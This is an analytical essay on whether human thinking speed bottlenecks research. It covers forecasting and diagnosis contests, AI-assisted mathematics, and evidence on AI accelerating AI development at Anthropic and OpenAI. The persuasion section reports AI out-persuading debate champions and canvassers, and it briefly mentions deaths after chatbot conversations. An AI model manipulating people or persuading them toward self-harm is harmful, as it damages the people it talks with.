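People think slowly. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. They base this on how many different actions a person could have chosen in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key.

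A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Slow fingers apparently don't explain this low rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without seeing it. One record holder memorised the cube's position, one of about 2^65 possibilities, in 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second, and then solved it in about seven seconds. If hands were the bottleneck, memorising would have been much quicker than solving. The world's best memoriser of binary digits manages 5 bits per second. Speech carries about 39 bits per second and reading up to 45, while the senses take in about a billion.

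*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. Research depends on deliberate thought, so the objection matters little here. A bigger problem is that the measure counts choices without regard to their value. A mathematician who spends a year finding a one-page proof produces about 3,000 bits, as many as the typist does in five minutes. The rate of 10 bits per second is therefore a poor guide to how well people think, but it does limit how fast they can learn and explain things.

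Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who learned at this rate day and night for a hundred years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) estimates that a person who reads two books a week from the age of eight to 78 finishes 7,280 books. A search engine can suggest better books but can't read them for that person. Every new researcher has to spend decades learning, and most of what they know is lost when they die.

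The psychologist George Miller estimated in 1956 that working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about, has room for about seven items. Experts partly get around this limit by packing more into each item. Chess players, for example, see a group of pieces as a single pattern, though even grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Paper and screens can store the rest, but the reader still has to bring it back into working memory a few items at a time.

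People are also slow at sharing what they know. In *Living Together* (2017), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence compares how much a mind computes with how much it can communicate. The ratio is about 10 for a computer and about 10^16 for a person, though the figure for the brain's computing power is little better than a guess. Speaking at 39 bits per second, a person would need about 26 years of nonstop talking to pass on those 4 gigabytes of lifetime learning, while a computer could send them to another over a gigabit connection in about half a minute.

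### Whether a brain implant would help

Elon Musk has said that people have "a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow, and that his company Neuralink aims to connect brains to computers so that people can keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would be enough. They suspect that people overestimate how fast they think, because someone who could think any of a thousand thoughts in the next second may feel as if they were thinking all of them, when they will think only one.

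In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) expects real gains from better implants but doubts that the gains will grow in proportion to the number of electrodes. A recording may show that a word is active in the brain, but the person may want to say it, be reading it, or be trying not to say it, and only the person can confirm which. Similarly, a skilled cube solver makes just a few decisions a second and leaves the rest to practised movements, so a device that skipped the movements would still be limited by the speed of the decisions.

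Jiang also points out that mammal brains vary in volume by a factor of several thousand but keep nearly the same rhythms, perhaps because muscles work at similar speeds across species. A brain that evolved to run a body may not contain a much faster stream of intentions. Jiang accepts that it might, since nobody has measured it.

Existing brain–computer interfaces are slower than hands. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports under 0.5 bits per second for one such device and about 5 to 6 for a mouse. Zheng and Meister cite an implant that decodes intended handwriting at 1.5 bits per second, and another that decodes speech at 62 words a minute, half the typist's speed. These devices can be very valuable to people who can't move or speak, but they give no advantage to a healthy researcher.

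An interface that put knowledge into the brain would matter more, because it could shorten the decades of training. Jiang doubts that this could work for physical skills, because a pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands and would be useless to someone with different hands. But Jiang leaves open whether it could work for facts and theories, which is what researchers would want it for.

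### Deutsch's universal minds

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that none of these limits is fundamental. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as universal explainers, who can understand anything that any mind could understand. His argument draws on the theory of computation and runs roughly as follows:

1. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another one can, given enough time and memory.
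2. A person with pencil and paper can follow any program step by step.
3. Therefore no machine can have a thought that is beyond people in principle.
4. Therefore a machine can be better only in speed and memory, and tools can give people more of both.

The third step holds only if time doesn't matter. Suppose an AI model does a hundred billion arithmetic operations for each word it writes, and a person does one operation every ten seconds. Working out a single word by hand would take the person about 30,000 years, and they would understand no more than when they started.

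Deutsch could answer that understanding something doesn't require copying every step. Astronomers understand a planet's orbit without following its atoms, because good explanations leave almost everything out. This is a fair point, but it depends on every important explanation being short enough to learn in a few decades with a small working memory, which the theory of computation doesn't guarantee.

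The fourth step is weaker for speed than for memory. Paper easily adds memory, but a tool such as a calculator speeds up only the parts of thinking it takes over. Even if Deutsch is right that machines could never be more than fast people with good memories, such machines might be enough for an intelligence explosion.

### Researchers sped up a thousandfold

Yudkowsky asked Chollet about AI researchers who could think a thousand times as fast. Speed would be their only advantage, since they would know no more than they do now and be no cleverer. They would do a year's thinking in just under nine hours, while everything around them kept its usual pace.

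| Delay in the outside world | How long it would seem to them |
|---|---|
| One second for a web page to load | 17 minutes |
| One day for a colleague to reply | 2.7 years |
| Three months to train a model | 250 years |
| Two years to build a factory | 2,000 years |

Pure mathematicians who thought a thousand times faster could do a century of work in about five weeks. AI researchers would gain less, because their computers would seem a thousand times slower to them. They could still plan each training run with extreme care and work on theory and small experiments while they waited. If thinking and waiting each take up half of a project, faster thinking can at most double its speed. Chollet's claim implies almost no gain, which is hard to believe, but a thousandfold gain is about as implausible.

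In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern considers a similar case, a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. A year passes inside the room for every day outside, and nobody can leave or send a message until the year is up. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for it. Researchers can't bring an entire library or laboratory, so one dead hard drive or missing ingredient could stall a project until the door opens. A group with no outsiders to contradict it can waste months on a mistake. People inside also age as usual, so earning a dozen PhDs there would still take half a lifetime. Hedge funds might pay to use the room, and engineers could find out in under 28 years of outside time whether a clock lasts 10,000 years, but the world would otherwise look much the same.

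A human mind running on a computer, or an AI of similar ability, would avoid most of these problems. It wouldn't grow old, and it could look things up, use the world's existing power plants and factories, and work on another project whenever it had to wait. Gwern suspects that people who see little value in faster thinking are picturing a mind locked in the room.

That may well be true, but switching projects only lets a mind outside the room finish more of them each year. A single project with long experiments still takes nearly as long as before.

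Gwern also argues that if AI tools keep getting faster and the people using them don't, the people's share of the time a task takes will approach 100%. Anyone in a hurry would then have a reason to replace those people once an AI is even slightly better at using the tools.

### People using AI as the unit of comparison

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People owe their power to technology. They have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate, which would make them "superintelligent" by prehistoric standards. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the idea of machines overtaking humans whose abilities stay fixed, and they see no useful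 sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

*AI as Normal Technology* accepts that people are slow, and that this is why computers win at chess. But it argues that speed is irrelevant in most areas, and that where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and stay in charge of the rest. Narayanan's slides of the same title list three kinds of limits on human ability: computational limits, as in chess, limits intrinsic to the task, as in writing, and missing knowledge, as in medical research. He argues that most tasks aren't limited by computation the way chess is.

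Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction, which is unusual in this debate. They chose two areas in which they think people already perform nearly as well as possible, because the remaining errors come from chance. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

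*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026, objects that people using AI can't, by definition, lose to AI, since any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the team. A person who copies out every answer will do exactly as well as the machine. Testing whether people are holding the work back requires comparing the team with the machine alone. The person contributes something if the team does better, and otherwise only adds delay. The prediction about forecasting and persuasion avoids this problem because it compares AI with people using simple tools.

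### Chess teams

Access to strong chess programs kept human players useful for some fifteen years after they had lost to machines on their own. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted games in which each side was a person with a computer. According to *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, the person had become useless to the team by about 2013, though Kasparov argued until at least 2017 that such teams could beat the strongest program.

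Chess programs kept improving after they surpassed the best human players. Scott Alexander's essay *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten) reports that a one-pawn head start was once enough for the best humans to win again, but the best programs can now overcome a handicap of about 2.4 pawns.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that computers outperform people at chess, so this history doesn't count against their prediction. But it shows that a team of people and computers can be the best player in the world for years and then be surpassed.

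### Forecasting

Forecasting world events is closer to the messy judgment that much research needs. The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests between AI systems and its Pros, who are some of its best human forecasters. In the spring of 2026, it had 173 bots forecast 297 questions about events in the following months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores against the Pros since the contests began, with zero meaning a tie.

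| Contest | Bot team's score | Were the Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

In the summer contest, ten Pros faced the ten best bots. Four Pros still beat every individual bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

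People and bots compete on the same leaderboard in the Metaculus Cup. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten. A bot was leading the summer Cup on 20 August, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that AI held five of the top ten places by then. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He has since changed his mind, though he has also been working with Preseen.

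ForecastBench, a test that compares AI with superforecasters (people selected for their outstanding accuracy), gives a similar result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, and that the forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Teams have consistently beaten individuals in randomised trials, so ForecastBench is a poor test of a prediction that is mainly about teams.

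Another reason for caution is that, on some questions, forecasters could see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated in August that no entrant, AI or superforecaster, had clearly beaten that price. Parity between AI and superforecasters on those questions may mean only that both were close to the market price.

The Metaculus contests are a better match, since they involve a team of trained people and current questions. Their results so far are consistent with the prediction, but also with the opposite view, because AI would have to reach human level before passing it.

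Narayanan and Kapoor defended the prediction in September 2025, before most of these results, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Alexander had objected that our ancestors on the savanna faced no pressure to become perfect forecasters, so people are unlikely to be near the limit. They replied that they had always meant people with tools. They argued that forecasting takes far less computation than chess, so trained teams with simple tools can get nearly all the accuracy the available data allow. Better data and AI-assisted research would raise people's performance too.

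It is uncertain how much the best people's performance could be improved on. Alexander discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets were only 3 to 6% more accurate than simple statistical models at predicting sports results and box-office revenue. He replies that leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, which makes sport unusually hard to predict. On Metaculus, the Pros beat guessing by about three times as much as markets did in sport.

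He gives a 70% chance that AI will far surpass top people, but his estimates of the benefit are modest. If a market of good forecasters gave an event a 50% chance and it then happened, the best possible AI might have given it between 54% and 62%. Narayanan and Kapoor never specified how big a lead would be meaningful, so both sides could think they had been right after a gain of that size.

People still seem to add something in forecasting, as they once did in chess. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, an AI system did worse than the market consensus on a hard set of questions, but combining the two gave better forecasts than the consensus alone. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also recommends using superforecasters with AI over using either alone. By November 2026, though, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting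 Agenda*, considered AI at least as good as top people on traditional questions. Conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, were still hard to test.

Even if people stay as accurate as AI, they may still limit progress because they are slow. Alexander asked an AI forecaster whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it consulted 212 sources and estimated a 7% chance. A human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, whereas a company could get a thousand such forecasts from the AI within days. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about accuracy even if people limit how much forecasting gets done.

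### Persuasion

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A lead that large should be impossible if trained people are close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. A canvasser who let the AI write every word would presumably close most of the gap, but would then contribute very little.

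The study doesn't quite test the prediction, which is limited to persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which AI tried to get people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity voluntarily. The same objection applies to the canvassers' donations. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* mentions people who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. Those deaths are closer to what the prediction covers, but they involve no comparison with a trained human persuader.

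A strict test of the prediction may never happen, since a contest to talk people into serious harm would be unethical. But the broader idea behind the prediction, that trained people are already about as persuasive as anyone can be, now looks wrong.

### Diagnosis

AI has also outperformed doctors by a wide margin on simulated cases. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science*, which it described in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through the cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

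Narayanan and Kapoor said that AI would far surpass people in relatively few real-world tasks, though they made no prediction about diagnosis. Diagnosis is a surprising addition to those tasks because it doesn't depend on rapid calculation or fast reactions. The comparison puts the doctors at a disadvantage in one respect, because the hardest cases would normally go to specialists. Finding out whether doctors still add anything would require comparing doctors using MAI-DxO with MAI-DxO alone.

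Even if AI is better than doctors at diagnosis, it can't necessarily replace them. Narayanan's slides cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice that hospitals stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. But official projections show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and doesn't attribute the projected growth to any known skill at which radiologists beat AI.

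### Mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, people went from doing most of the work to checking much of it within a year. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis that djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and over 65 times the average pace of those years. The pace may not last, because the systems may have been clearing a backlog of problems that suited them.

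In many of these cases, AI supplied the central idea. The computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that a Claude model, with no human input, found the core of a method that overturned a basic assumption about hard logic problems.

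Even checking no longer depends entirely on people. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day, the proof had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. People can still improve on what the machines produce. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that within days, researchers posted simpler proofs of the result about logic problems.

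People have kept pace with AI-assisted mathematics at least once. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which relays a report from The Verge, adds that the proof extends to a more general version of the hypothesis, and that a separate, human-only proof of that version came out the same day.

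Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction doesn't cover mathematics, and their argument about chance doesn't apply to it, because a theorem is either true or false. They could reply that mathematics is like chess, because a computer can check a proof much as it can tell who has won a game, so an AI can try many approaches and learn which ones work. However, mathematicians had access to powerful computers for decades, and much of their work was never rapid calculation.

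These results are the clearest evidence that human thinking can be the main limit on a field's progress. Mathematics needs no factories, mines or drug trials, so when machines took over more of the thinking, little else could slow progress. For the same reason, mathematics is a bad guide to fields where experiments take up most of the time.

### Keeping people in charge

People could also remain a bottleneck by choice. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. They point out that when people outsource a software project, specifying exactly what they want is a surprisingly large part of the job.

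But they also explain why the most thorough kind of supervision may not last. If people have to approve every action, they tend to start approving without checking, or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer audits, automatic monitoring and circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong. These would let people keep control without thinking as fast as the machines, and would remove people from most of the steps they now slow down.

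In their September 2025 reply, Narayanan and Kapoor add that even self-improving AI would not lead to superintelligence. Some obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems, so an AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. Their argument resembles Vinding's network model, in which replacing the people only means that the next slowest part limits progress.

How soon something other than people would limit progress depends on the field. AI research falls between mathematics and medicine in this respect. Most of it happens on computers, and a program can often score the results, but researchers still have to wait for computing power and a training run to test a promising idea for a large model.

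## What has happened as AI is used to build better AI

AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next models. This is the closest anyone has come to the loop Good imagined. It is closer than Intel's loop because the tool takes over some of the thinking as well as the calculation.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published the most figures. Its report *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That figure includes only lines of finished code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are included. By September, Claude was writing over 90% of code contributions, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October.

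Writing code is only part of research. Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, with people supervising. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and the general press covered the increase (e.g. Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, and their ratings may be wrong.

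OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures working time instead. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the people.

None of these figures measures how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If coding took half of researchers' time and AI did 90% of the coding instantly, research would go 1.8 times as fast. AI's share can also rise without saving much time, because AI does some work that people would have skipped. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of software errors. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic probably would not have spent that much time on it.

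The work left for people is mostly deciding what to do. OpenAI reports that high-level planning is still a tiny part of what its agents write. People also had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up some code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In another test, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and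 written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic has tested judgment more directly, using 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then compared the proposal with the researcher's choice. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, but choosing moments when the researcher did badly favored the models. On 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time, which suggests that Claude's judgment would still be a poor replacement for a good researcher's.

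### How much faster people work

The best experiment on how AI affects developers' speed is out of date. In early 2025, METR randomly chose which tasks a group of open-source software developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes part of the slowdown to their inexperience with AI. He adds that METR could not run such a trial on today's tools because developers no longer want to work without them. In a later METR survey, engineers and researchers estimated on average that AI made them about twice as productive.

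Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks this is somewhat too high. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier Anthropic survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The 2025 trial also makes it hard to put much weight on anyone's impression of their own speed.

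Kwa instead tried to estimate the speed-up from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. His estimate then depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, which is Jones and Tonetti's σ.

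If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, as Amdahl's law assumes, even instant coding could only double a researcher's output, and researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. They produced eight times as much, so this limit apparently doesn't hold, unless most of the extra code is nearly worthless.

With σ at 1, the gain is the square root of 8, or 2.83. It stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for plausible values of σ from 0.5 to 2. If σ is low, researchers would have moved most of their time out of coding, so they must be coding about 23 times as fast to produce that much code. If σ is high, they would code for most of the day and need to be only about five times as fast. The two effects nearly cancel out, partly by luck, because they do so only when code output has risen about 7.4-fold.

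Kwa lowers his estimate to about 2.5, and some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. AI may write longer code for the same purpose. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. People also have AI write things they would never have bothered to write by hand, and some simply enjoy using it.

The amount of code may no longer be a useful measure. According to the same securities filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. For that increase, Kwa's formula gives a gain of 3.7 if σ is 0.5 and 6.7 if σ is 1, so its answer now depends heavily on σ. If the two figures count the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and engineers probably didn't become nearly five times as useful.

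### How much faster AI improves

A company's engineers can work much faster without the company progressing much faster. The best evidence on progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For the eleven-week assessment, METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

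The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is only 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

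METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. If so, AI alone makes progress roughly 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The public can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Its public statements were also more cautious than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an August report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.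 METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A similar acceleration had happened before AI did much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. This happened around the time companies developed reasoning models and began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. In another analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of capability. People can therefore nearly double the pace by finding a better method, and the timing of a speed-up doesn't prove that AI caused it.

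*When AI builds itself* also reports that the length of tasks AI can complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. The three models it gives as examples don't show this speedup. Their time horizons went from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that, which is about four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second. Three models are too few to establish a trend in either direction, and METR's analysis of the index is better evidence.

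### Whether computing power limits the gain

If the number of machine researchers grows and the supply of computers doesn't, the researchers may spend most of their time waiting to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure how serious this would be. They used σ again, this time to measure how easily more research labour can make up for less computing power.

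Suppose labour and computing power are equally important at the start, and a company then gets 10 or 1,000 times as much labour but no more computing power.

| σ | Research with 10 times the labour | Research with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No faster | No faster |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 1 | 3.2 times as fast | 32 times as fast |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times as fast | 330 times as fast |

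At σ = 0, research needs a fixed amount of computing power for each hour of labour, so adding researchers without adding computing power doesn't speed it up. At σ = 0.5, extra researchers help a little, but they can never more than double the speed of research. At σ = 1 or above, there is no limit to how much they can speed it up.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. The first compared labour with total research computing power and gave a σ of 2.58. The second allowed for the growing size of the best models, which means a full-sized experiment needs more computing power every year, and gave a σ of about zero. The data therefore fit both an explosion on fixed hardware and no speed-up. Which version is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

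Direct estimates of how much faster people would have to work for AI progress to double also disagree. Kwa cites a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which overall progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so people would have to work 3.5 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times and reports that another group of forecasters puts it at about eight. It also quotes Anthropic's statement that the speed-up would have to be roughly ten times what the company observed, which Redwood takes to mean about forty times. That now looks too high, because if METR is right that AI already accounts for most of a doubling, either Anthropic's people have become far faster than even they think, or doubling progress takes much less than a fortyfold speed-up.

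Computing power is clearly scarce, though. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the workloads it analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly found other uses for about 85% of the freed computing power, so they evidently had more experiments to run than they had computing power for. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

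Better software can partly relieve the shortage. In an investor video transcribed by Willison (2026), Anthropic describes software improvements it calls compute multipliers. A fourfold multiplier lets the company train the same model with 25 units of computing power instead of 100. Experiments of a given kind also need less computing power, so the same computers can test more ideas. But the shortage returns if the company uses the savings to train a bigger model and researchers have to test their ideas at the new size. Anthropic expects Claude to find such multipliers by itself, "faster and faster", though it made this prediction while selling shares.

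Kwa estimates that the supply of computers triples each year. Under Greenblatt's formula, that makes research about 1.6 times as productive each year, even if researchers get no faster.

### Whether returns diminish

For machine researchers to accelerate their own progress, the returns ratio (*r*) has to be above 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked at estimates of *r* for several kinds of software. Most were above 1, including about 1.4 for image recognition, but the estimate for the chess program Stockfish was about 0.8. In later work with Tom Houlden, Davidson used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with 1.2 in the middle.

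The values of *r* in this range lead to very different outcomes. With fully automated research, fixed hardware and the same λ of 0.75, each doubling of software efficiency would take 8% less time than the last if *r* is 1.2, but more than twice as long as the last if *r* is 0.4. In the second case, progress would soon become very slow.

Data on AI itself give a rough check. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. Research effort has also been growing, and *r* depends on both growth rates. Suppose a company doubles its research staff and triples its computers every year. By Greenblatt's formula, its research effort rises 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency then doubles 2.58 times while effort doubles 1.26 times, so *r* is about 2.

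However, the explosion argument is about labour growing while computing power stays fixed. Doubling labour alone raises research effort by only 46%, which lowers the estimate from 2 to about 1.1, barely above the threshold of 1. The true figure could be higher, because more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. It could be lower if some of the efficiency gains appear only in larger models, since companies would then have needed their growing supply of computers to get them. The staff growth is only an assumption, so this example mainly shows how easily the result can move from one side of 1 to the other.

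In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress, rather than hardware, has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had typically assumed. The importance of algorithms favours the explosion argument, because machine researchers could improve software without new factories. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need it to find better algorithms.

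In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi argued that returns were falling steeply. He noted that annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, and the best models were already close to that, so their gains had to shrink no matter how fast they were improving. Rising spending doesn't prove that *r* is below 1 either, since Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in computer chips, where *r* was about 5.

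El Louadi had better support for saying that no AI system had shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement, and that people had come up with every major design advance from 2023 to 2025. The first claim is still true a year later, since people still direct the process. The second is a weaker guide to the future now that AI has supplied the central ideas for major results in mathematics. *When AI builds itself* adds that fundamentally new ideas in AI come only every few years, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

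### Bottlenecks that move

Code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than people can review it. The company now has Claude do some of the reviewing too. Anthropic ran this automated reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Staff also come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

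Sometimes AI removes a bottleneck. OpenAI's researchers used to bring problems with their experiments to colleagues' office hours. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took their problems to AI agents instead, and one team stopped holding office hours. Anthropic says that getting its models to run on a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. In 2026, Claude Mythos did it for AMD chips in three days, with almost no human help.

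In science more generally, the bottleneck seems to be moving from thinking of ideas to testing them. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech (*AI in Science*, 2026). On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Vinding's network model predicts this, although the figures are the scientists' own impressions. A longer backlog can also be useful if scientists test the best ideas first.

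*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates how much faster research goes when researchers choose better hypotheses to test. The simulated researchers differ only in how often they identify the best hypothesis instead of picking one at random, and each test takes the same time for all of them. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, a researcher who identifies the best one 10% of the time makes a productive choice in 19% of tests (10% by skill and 9% by luck). A researcher who identifies it 90% of the time makes a productive choice in 91% of tests and progresses 4.8 times as fast. Even if productive hypotheses were extremely rare, the second researcher could be at most nine times as fast.

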